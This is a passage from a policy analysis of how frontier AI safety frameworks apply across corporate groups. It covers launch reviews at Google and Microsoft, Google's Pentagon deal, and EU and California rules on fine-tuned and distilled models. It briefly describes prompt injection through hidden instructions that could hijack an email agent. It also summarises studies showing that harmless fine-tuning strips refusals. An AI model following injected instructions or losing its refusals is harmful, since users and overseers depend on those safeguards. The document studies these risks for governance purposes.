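| OpenAI, May 2026 | OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited | Models covered by California's law or the EU's systemic-risk rules | Not mentioned | Two companies named; acquired units not mentioned | Left to the Preparedness Framework |
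| G42, February 2025 | G42 | G42's frontier models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not specified; a governance board oversees compliance |

### Reading the silence about affiliates

If a safety framework names only the company, a lawyer could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover affiliates, since the company could easily have added "and its subsidiaries". A manager at the same company might see nothing unusual in the omission. People who work at Amazon say "Amazon" when they mean everything Amazon owns, and they may write a safety framework without considering that anyone would read the name differently.

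The consequences of choosing between these readings depend on the named company's position in its group. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are the parent companies of their groups, so the only doubt is whether their frameworks cover their subsidiaries. Google also has a parent and sister companies, so it is unclear whether its framework covers those too.

The wording of Amazon's framework suggests that it covers subsidiaries. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, is a separate legal entity, but the framework calls its data centres "our data centers" and relies on its security controls to protect frontier models, so "Amazon" can't mean only the parent company. The framework also becomes part of an "Amazon-wide" governance programme, which would be an odd term if the framework applied only to the parent.

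The evidence for Meta is similar but a little weaker. Meta lists Instagram and WhatsApp, both of which it bought, among the products in which its teams use AI, and it describes a mandatory risk review for new launches "across the company". But the product list comes from a passage about Meta's history with AI, and the launch review covers much more than frontier models. Neither establishes whom the framework covers, though both suggest that Meta thought of itself as one business when writing it.

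Microsoft's phrase "first party" also suggests that the framework includes subsidiaries. Companies normally use the phrase to distinguish their own products from those of outside suppliers, and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, is not really an outside supplier. If LinkedIn trained a frontier model, the laws that define the framework's scope could apply to it whatever Microsoft had written, so excluding it would gain Microsoft very little. Still, "at Microsoft" is loose enough that a subsidiary with its own managers and its own lab could argue that the framework doesn't cover it.

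Google's wording suggests that the framework covers Google's subsidiaries but not Alphabet, Waymo or Isomorphic. The glossary consistently uses "Google" to separate inside from outside, and Google could have named the wider group, as it did in its Hiroshima report. The best argument for a broader reading is that the lab's models serve the whole of Alphabet, so a boundary around Google divides work that is organised across the group. That is a good reason for Alphabet to adopt the framework itself, but it doesn't show that Alphabet has done so.

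OpenAI is the only case where naming companies might narrow the promise. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU Code of Practice. This list only allocates legal duties. The testing procedures apply to models that "OpenAI" has deployed, with no limit to those two companies, so they would probably apply if a third company in the group trained a covered model. There would be some doubt about who would answer for a failure, because lawyers often infer that a list of some things excludes the rest, and the third company would then appear to have no responsibility under either the law or the Code.

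The narrow reading, that the framework covers only the parent company, makes almost no sense for G42. G42 is a holding company that mainly owns other companies, and Inception is the subsidiary that makes models, so a framework limited to the parent would cover very little.

It is harder to tell whether the frameworks cover acquired units, because none of these texts mentions them. If Amazon bought a start-up that had already trained a frontier model, its framework might not apply until Amazon's own staff had worked on the model, because Amazon wouldn't have developed it. The same might be true if Meta bought the start-up, although Meta defines "development" to include evaluation as well as training, so preparing the model for launch might be enough. Google's framework would probably apply once Google owned the start-up, because its definition depends on how the model compares with "other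 Google models", not on who trained it. Microsoft's would apply if the frontier laws covered the model. But the start-up might remain a separate subsidiary with its own managers and launch dates, and none of the four companies specifies how soon after the purchase it would have to start following the parent's procedure.

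## How do company-wide AI rules and a lab's own framework fit together?

A large technology company's frontier safety framework is usually narrower than its company-wide AI rules. The framework covers a few models and a few catastrophic risks. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or an image generator produces indecent pictures, the company-wide rules apply instead. Examples of these rules are Google's AI Principles and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Meta's mandatory launch review and Amazon's "Amazon-wide" governance programme serve a similar purpose.

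Google DeepMind says it uses its framework "alongside Google's AI Principles". The lab writes the framework and Google controls the Principles, so the arrangement depends on who decides when the lab and Google disagree, and on what happens when Google changes the Principles.

### From Gemini to Chrome

The AI Principles are short and general. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls them "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions. Laurie Richardson runs trust and safety at Google, and Helen King runs responsibility at the lab.

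Google makes these decisions in review forums. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it reviews frontier models separately from the applications it builds on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews the models and "approves model releases". Before releasing Gemini 3, for example, Google tested it against the Critical Capability Levels in the lab's framework, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from outside firms such as Apollo Research. At launch, it published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy.

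This forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" that the framework mentions but doesn't name. Its authority seems to extend beyond the lab because, according to Google's report, "our model launches" go to the forum, with no exception for models from other teams. Nothing similar applies to Waymo or Alphabet's other companies.

A product team that wants to use the model then goes through a second review, which involves a shared Google launch system, central risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application. Google's Chrome browser shows why this second review matters. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks on websites, it added a separate AI model that can block actions the user didn't intend. It also limited which data the agent can reach and requires a person to confirm payments and social media posts. The framework's tests, which check for abilities such as helping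 with a serious cyberattack, would not have led to any of these safeguards.

Each group of reviewers can apparently block a release at its own stage. Chrome can't ship a model that the lab's forum has refused, but if Chrome's reviewers refuse a feature, the model behind it can still reach the public through the Gemini app. Google doesn't explain who has the final say when an executive wants to release a model that the forum has refused.

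Google gives the AGI Futures Council no power to approve or refuse a launch, although the council looks senior enough to settle such a dispute. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, which makes it an unusual link between the lab's work and the parent company. The council only offers "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks.

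A serious dispute would therefore probably go to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day management of the lab to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai. At the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and Fortune (2026) suggested Google might want "a tighter grip" on the lab. Pichai would have to weigh a safety objection against a delay, and he also answers to shareholders for delays.

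### How Microsoft reviews a launch

Microsoft's frontier framework is part of the company's own rules, not the work of a semi-independent lab. Microsoft first wrote its Responsible AI Standard in 2019, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the Standard over the past year. The core requirements apply to every AI model, platform service and application. Microsoft adds requirements for particular scenarios, including frontier models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A team that follows the frontier requirements should also meet the expectations of the Frontier Governance Framework. The Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, must review any change to that framework before Microsoft adopts it.

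At Microsoft, a launch begins with a short set of factual questions. The answers determine the product's risk level and the requirements its team must meet. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI cases through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

A smaller number go to the Sensitive Uses programme, which the Office of Responsible AI runs. A product qualifies if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The programme handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months. That figure counts submissions, so it doesn't measure how often reviewers refuse a launch.

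Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, went through this review because it acts on a user's behalf. The reviewers worried, among other things, that someone could hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page or document. In response, the product team made Cowork ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June, perhaps later than it would have without the review.

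The power to refuse is clearest for frontier models, where Microsoft's Executive Officers or their delegates make the final decision. For other products, Microsoft describes the Office of Responsible AI as providing oversight and guidance, so it is unclear whether the office can block a launch by itself. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, supervises the whole programme. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from every part of the business. The council would be a natural place to settle a dispute, but it holds oversight meetings quarterly, and a product team with a launch date may not want to wait.

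### Microsoft's own models and OpenAI's

Microsoft AI, the division that develops the MAI models, must follow the Standard's requirements for both models and finished products. For the image generator MAI-Image-1, the team filtered the training data, tested the model without safeguards, and then added filters for prompts and images. After a separate child safety review, it made the filters stricter and accepted that they would block some harmless images.

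MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model that reached public preview in August 2026, raised broader concerns, including that it could help with cyberattacks. The frontier framework also applies to it if one of the frontier AI laws covers it. Microsoft calls the model "medium-sized", but that description isn't enough to determine whether any of those laws does.

OpenAI's models mostly fall outside the frontier framework, as the previous section explained, but the Standard still covers the Microsoft products that contain them. Its Developer Chapter applies to platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, including those that run on another company's model. A new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses or supplies an application that someone else built. So if Microsoft puts an OpenAI model into Copilot or sells access to it through its cloud service, Microsoft's reviewers examine that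 product or service. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025) notes that Microsoft had tightened its checks on models in its Azure OpenAI service. OpenAI remains responsible for deciding whether the underlying model is too dangerous to release.

The two companies once tried to make that decision together. In 2021 they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release. In 2023 Microsoft cited GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

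The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in court, saying that the model posed no huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents", as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported. If these accounts are right, the board's approval mattered only as long as Microsoft chose to wait for it.

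### The weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles grew out of a dispute over military work. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Staff protested, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). The Principles, published that year, ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

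In 2018, DeepMind made its own pledge to take no part in making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else who did. These weapons select and attack people without a human decision. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed the pledge.

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day. The framework had never included the weapons limit, so someone who read only that document would have missed the change.

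Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced the new Principles in a joint post. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. In the new Principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons. Google's 2026 progress report explains the revision in more general terms, as reflecting the company's latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

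Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, quotes this remark and argues that it is inconsistent with the announcement (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Hassabis may have meant that the company's values were the same, but the new wording requires a reviewer to make a judgement about a weapons contract that the old wording would have let them reject without further argument.

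### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amended an existing contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. It reportedly gives Google no veto over how the military uses the models (Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026)). A Google spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026)). Without a veto, Google would have little way to hold the Pentagon to that view.

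Google defended the agreement as support for national security. In a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it stressed that it was one of many AI and cloud companies providing such services. OpenAI and xAI already had similar agreements. Refusing also had a visible downside, because the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company rejected the same kind of terms.

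About 600 Google employees, including senior leaders, had signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse the Pentagon AI deal, but this time management did not back down. Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* (2026) reports that the employees objected to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Some of the objectors left. Turner had written a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied, and Turner resigned after the company signed. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had also quit over the contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids at the lab, resigned in October over both the Pentagon agreement and Google's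 work for Israel's military (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Google's internal review has still turned away some military work since the company dropped its written prohibition. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Reviewers had a specific project to judge in that case, whereas the classified agreement supplies a general-purpose model and leaves most decisions about its use to the customer. Google's reviewers may never see how the customer uses it.

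### Could the lab have stopped it?

The lab's formal power is over the release of models. Its forum could in principle have withheld Gemini from everyone, but Gemini was already on sale, and offering an approved model to another customer is a commercial decision for Google. The lab's framework covers dangerous capabilities and has no rule against selling to an army. The framework might matter if the Pentagon wanted a version of Gemini that lacked safeguards the lab had relied on when it accepted the remaining risk. The original approval would then no longer apply to the product, and the lab would have good grounds to demand a new one.

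DeepMind's 2018 pledge addresses weapons directly, but Google could argue that the pledge never bound it, because DeepMind made the pledge and Google signed the contract. DeepMind is in a more awkward position, because its staff build Gemini and the pledge covers "support" for autonomous weapons as well as making them. Turner thinks the contract appears to violate the pledge. Whether it does depends partly on how the military uses Gemini, which outsiders can't check.

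The lab is left with personal influence. Hassabis told his biographer that he had come to prefer a seat "at the table" over formal guarantees, so he could help decide safety questions as they arose. Turner replies that this dispute was about as clear a test as the lab would ever face, and that the objectors got no binding concession. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner is also a critic who had just lost the argument, and he couldn't see everything that senior executives said to each other. Still, he is right that such influence gives the lab no way to refuse, because Google could listen to Hassabis and sign anyway.

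### Wider coverage or firmer limits?

The best argument for company-wide rules is their broad coverage. Frontier frameworks would have covered little of the harm from the drone contest, Copilot's access to people's email or an image generator's depiction of children. A company-wide reviewer can also examine a product built on someone else's model, and can expect attention from teams that have never read the lab's framework. For most harms, broad coverage matters more than permanence. Microsoft has good reasons to rewrite its Standard as agents become more common, and few people would want it to keep the 2019 version unchanged.

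An absolute limit is different, because its value lies in holding even when the company has strong reasons to drop it. If a lab depends on a limit in its parent's rules, the parent can remove it. DeepMind obtained a promise against military use when Google bought it in 2014, and its staff could later point to Google's Principles as well. Google removed the protection in the Principles with a blog post, and the head of DeepMind helped to announce the change.

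Writing the weapons limit into the lab's framework might not have preserved it, since Google controls the lab, which has already revised the framework three times. Giving someone outside the company a right to object would have helped more. Turner favours binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Voluntary commitments are weaker. For example, Microsoft promises to publish material changes to its frontier framework within 30 days of adopting them, so the public may not learn that a limit has been removed until after it stops applying.

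## Does the framework follow a model that a product team fine-tunes or distils?

Before releasing a frontier model that the lab has tested, product teams usually train it further, make a smaller copy, or connect it to other software, as Google did when it let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. Whether the lab's safety framework then requires new tests depends on what the developer counts as a new model and which changes it thinks matter.

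### How a model changes on its way to a product

Training a model adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A fine-tune is a version of a model made by training it further, usually on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning can add skills, for instance if a team trains the model on biology papers. It can also weaken behaviours the lab trained into the model, such as refusing to help plan an attack.

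Distillation produces a separate, usually smaller model. The developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model on them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability and costs far less to run. It may not acquire the teacher's refusals, particularly if the developer collected only helpful answers to ordinary questions.

A team can also change a product without training the model. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, or give the model tools for searching the web and running code. The weights stay the same, but a model that can run code and correct its own errors is more useful to a hacker than one that can only suggest code.

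Recent experiments suggest that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on seven chat models. When the researchers trained them on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, all 21 fine-tunes became more likely to comply with harmful requests, by a median of 22 percentage points. Two similar datasets also weakened refusal, Dolly in 18 fine-tunes and Code-Alpaca in 15.

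Training on narrow tasks mostly made little difference, although training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Most of the fine-tunes used LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, increased harmful compliance more, and the resulting models complied with 41–84% of harmful requests. Results varied by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point. A team that has tested one fine-tune therefore can't assume that another made the same way will be equally safe.

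*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a worse result for maths. Training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safeguards of two open models, though less than training on harmful material did. The two papers used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, a product team can't conclude that its model is safe just because the training data is harmless.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends repeating the safety tests before releasing a harmless fine-tune, in every language the product will serve, including languages absent from the training data. It also recommends having a native speaker check a sample of the answers, because the automated judge can score them wrongly. The researchers ran their main experiments on one Apple laptop, where training on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes.

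These experiments used fairly small models. A lab that sells access to a large model can add separate filters, which fine-tuning leaves in place. But the results are a reason to doubt any rule that uses the amount of computation to decide which fine-tunes need safety tests.

### Google looks for new abilities

Google DeepMind treats two versions as one model if their basic abilities come "primarily" from a single large training run. An ordinary fine-tune of Gemini therefore counts as the same model, whichever team makes it, and stays within the framework. But the lab doesn't necessarily repeat the full assessment of dangerous capabilities that it does before a model's first release.

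After a model is trained further, the lab checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using evidence such as its size and general benchmark scores. The lab may also run quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the lab believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

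This procedure could miss a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals without gaining any abilities. That is a serious gap if the model has reached one of the framework's Critical Capability Levels, because its safeguards may be the main reason the lab judged it safe to release. The gap matters little for a model far below those levels, which couldn't contribute much to a severe attack even without refusals.

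Such a model needs approval before it goes to outside users, which may help here because approval depends partly on how well the safeguards work. A cautious lab would seek approval for every new version, but the framework doesn't clearly require this. After release, the lab says only that it "may" update its risk assessment in response to monitoring. The framework also doesn't require a product team elsewhere in Google to tell the lab that it has trained a new version.

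New tools and system prompts raise a different problem, because the lab usually checks a model after a training run and these changes don't involve one. The lab tries to deal with this in advance by testing the model with the kinds of software people are likely to build around it, which works if the lab predicts that software correctly.

A distilled model may fall outside the framework. Suppose Google trains a small student from scratch on Gemini's answers. The student has its own training run, so it would naturally count as a new model, although someone could argue that its abilities still stem "primarily" from Gemini's. If its general abilities are close to those of other Google models, it probably counts as a new frontier model and needs a full assessment before release, which is stricter than the rule for a fine-tune. If its abilities fall short of that level, the lab "may" check whether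 it needs an assessment but doesn't have to.

A distilled model could therefore keep much of its teacher model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, lose enough general ability to no longer count as a frontier model, and be released without being tested for biological risks. Google's ordinary launch review would still apply, and the lab might well test the model anyway.

### OpenAI and Microsoft use different triggers

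OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers deployments as well as models, including any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risks. Examples include releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it, and adding significant new features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer apply. OpenAI's rule is better suited than Google's to cases where a model's abilities stay the same but its safeguards or surroundings change.

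The framework also covers distilled models and minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under a footnote, however, if OpenAI has found that a model is below its "High" capability threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

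Fewer versions will qualify for this exception as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached "Critical", the threshold above High. A small model distilled from Astra would be unlikely to qualify for an exception for models below High, at least for cyber risks. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the framework applies. Google's framework does not assign that decision to a specific person or group.

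OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but its newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a duty for models covered by the EU's AI Act. OpenAI must update its safety report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Further training could undermine that case, and so could building the model into a riskier product.

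Microsoft relies more on the amount of computation. It screens a fine-tuned model when the fine-tuning reaches a third of the base model's computation, whether the base model is its own or another company's. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The screening consists of benchmarks for general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, so it would probably miss a model whose only change was that it had stopped refusing harmful requests.

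Microsoft has a broader rule, which is to repeat its deeper assessment after a material change in a deployed model's risk profile, such as "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities". It also repeats the initial screening at least every six months for models within the framework, to account for fine-tuning and new tools.

Microsoft added its definition of substantial fine-tuning in February 2026, and its one-third figure matches a threshold the European Commission set in July 2025. The Commission uses the threshold to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties of its own, while Microsoft uses it to decide what to test. There is no obvious reason the same number should suit both purposes.

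### The EU's one-third line

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model is part of the same lifecycle. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the lifecycle, even if it gives a fine-tuned version a new name.

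The rules change if the model is altered by a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who isn't acting on its behalf. A modifier becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modifier used more than a third as much computation as training the original took.

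Few modifications come close to that threshold. The European Commission says in an FAQ that it set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission moves responsibility above the threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. The experiments on refusals make that doubtful, since two nearly identical fine-tunes of the same model can behave quite differently.

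Distillation is harder to classify. The Commission lists it among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, which suggests that a provider's own distilled models may belong to the original model's lifecycle. But a student model with its own large training run could start a new lifecycle. The Act would then presume that it poses systemic risk only if its own training used more than 10^25 operations.

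The provider of a distilled model doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher, but does count the computation used to produce the teacher's answers unless those answers are publicly available. Leaving out the teacher's training can greatly lower the total. The Commission estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A student with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold.

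Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a trillion-parameter teacher generated all the training data, that would add 2 × 10^25 operations and take the student over the threshold. If the developer instead downloaded the same data from a public website, the student would stay below it.

### A sister company's fine-tune

Suppose a lab trains a base model with 6 × 10^26 operations. A sister company fine-tunes it with 10^25 operations and sells the result in Europe.

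One third of the original computation is 2 × 10^26 operations. The sister company's fine-tuning used 10^25, a twentieth of that, so the company doesn't become a provider. But 10^25 operations is also the total training computation at which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The result is different if the sister company can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the base model and can't estimate it. The Commission then replaces the usual threshold with a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because the base model has systemic risk. The sister company has used three times that amount, so it becomes the provider of the fine-tuned model and must notify the Commission, assess the systemic risks and reduce them.

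The same fine-tune can therefore create very different duties depending on what the sister company knows, which gives the company good reason to ask the lab for the figure. Companies in the same group can usually share such information easily, so the lower threshold should rarely apply to them.

Neither calculation matters if the sister company was acting on the lab's behalf. The fine-tune would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the lab, as provider, would have to include it in its own risk assessment. The Commission doesn't explain how "on behalf of" applies to companies with the same parent. It says that who modified the model should be judged case by case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface.

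If the sister company uploads training examples to the lab's fine-tuning service and the weights stay at the lab, there is a good case that the lab itself has modified the model. If the lab hands over a copy of the weights and the sister company trains it for its own product, the sister company looks like a downstream modifier. But if the lab commissions the work and sells the result under its own name, the sister company is acting on the lab's behalf, even when it holds a copy of the weights.

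Real corporate groups often split these roles among more companies. A third company may own the data centre that holds the weights, and a fourth may employ the engineers, as other Alphabet companies do for DeepMind Technologies. The company that controls the weights may then have no say over the product. Who ordered the fine-tune and whose product it serves would be better evidence than who controls the weights. Having the same parent shouldn't be enough to show that a sister company is acting for the lab, because it may be running its own business.

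The choice matters most for fine-tunes below the one-third threshold. If the sister company acts for itself, it has no duties as a model provider, and the lab's assessment may cover only the original model. Customers could then be using a version whose systemic risks nobody has assessed, although the Act's separate rules for finished AI systems might still apply.

### The same case in California

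California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning along with the original training. In this case the total is 6.1 × 10^26, but the base model was already far above the threshold. Fine-tuning would matter more for a base model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, because another 10^25 would make it a frontier model.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report.

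If the lab releases the fine-tune itself, the answer depends on what its framework says. The fine-tuning used less than 2% of the original computation, so a lab with a one-third rule like Microsoft's wouldn't need to publish anything. A lab whose rule depends on new capabilities, as Google's does, would need to publish a report if the fine-tune had gained any. A fine-tune that had only lost its refusals might not need a report under either rule. The law does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a lab that wrote a strict definition couldn't ignore it later.

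If the sister company releases the fine-tune, the first question is whether that company counts as a frontier developer, which the next section discusses. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on SB 53, argues that the law needs to be clearer about modifications by third parties. The transfer between the two companies might not require a report either. Under the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The lab could argue that it gave the sister company the base model for further development.

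SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a computing threshold for fine-tuned models, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The bill also treated adding tools and removing safeguards as modifications. SB 53 is less precise and leaves more of these decisions to developers.

### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 that the company had customised for search. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The companies' accounts of the test have changed over time.

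In February 2023 the chatbot became notorious for telling a journalist that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across it months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true of the first tests, but it doesn't establish which model Microsoft was using by 2022.

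Later that year, in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the board's reviews, which had included GPT-4, came before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A test on Bing users seems to fit that description. The passage doesn't mention India, and it could still be accurate if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test had started, but a reader would naturally assume the review came first.

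Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw initially told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 after The New Yorker published its investigation. Companies seldom admit such things without good reason, so the use of GPT-4 is fairly well established. The evidence that the board hadn't approved the test is weaker, because it comes from The New Yorker's reporting and a former OpenAI researcher's testimony.

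OpenAI's side of the story also comes mainly from individuals. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test but that its leadership didn't know about it at the time. Both can be true if "leadership" means the board of directors, or if the advice came from more junior staff. One director, Tasha McCauley, reportedly learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

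If Microsoft ran a similar test in Europe today, the newer rules might not stop it. Microsoft's own framework probably wouldn't require screening unless the customisation had used more than a third of the compute used to train GPT-4. Below that threshold, Microsoft wouldn't normally become the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines either. The duty to assess GPT-4 would stay with OpenAI, which could do little about a test it didn't know about. By these accounts, OpenAI also couldn't prevent a test it had advised against.

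## Who is the "frontier developer" in California and New York?

California and New York put most of their AI safety duties on the "frontier developer", the person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training. A parent company that paid for the training, or a sister company that sells the model, may have no duties, but their revenue helps determine how much the developer has to do.

### The definitions

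California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026, in wording very close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. It also adopts California's threshold for a frontier model, more than 10^26 training operations. Four other terms matter for corporate groups, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them roughly as follows:

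- "Frontier developer": anyone who trained a frontier model or "initiated" its training, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power.
- "Affiliate": a parent, subsidiary or sister company, whether the control is direct or runs through other companies.
- "Large frontier developer": a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
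- "Deploy": to make a frontier model available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and comply with a safety framework. It must summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

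### Breaking one's own framework

If a large frontier developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to missing reports and misleading statements. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

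A framework that began as a voluntary document therefore binds at least one company by statute, but that company still decides most of what the framework promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill sets no particular standards. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, so a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

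The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the committee's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a group that just reaches the threshold, and a much smaller share for Alphabet or Microsoft.

### Affiliates count only towards revenue

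Both laws use the word "affiliate" only to calculate revenue. They don't require an affiliate to publish a framework, follow the developer's framework or report an incident.

Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a rich group from avoiding the threshold by putting its lab in a subsidiary that earns very little and selling the products through another company. The threshold matters because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a transparency report, but the attorney general can't use these provisions to fine it for failing to do so.

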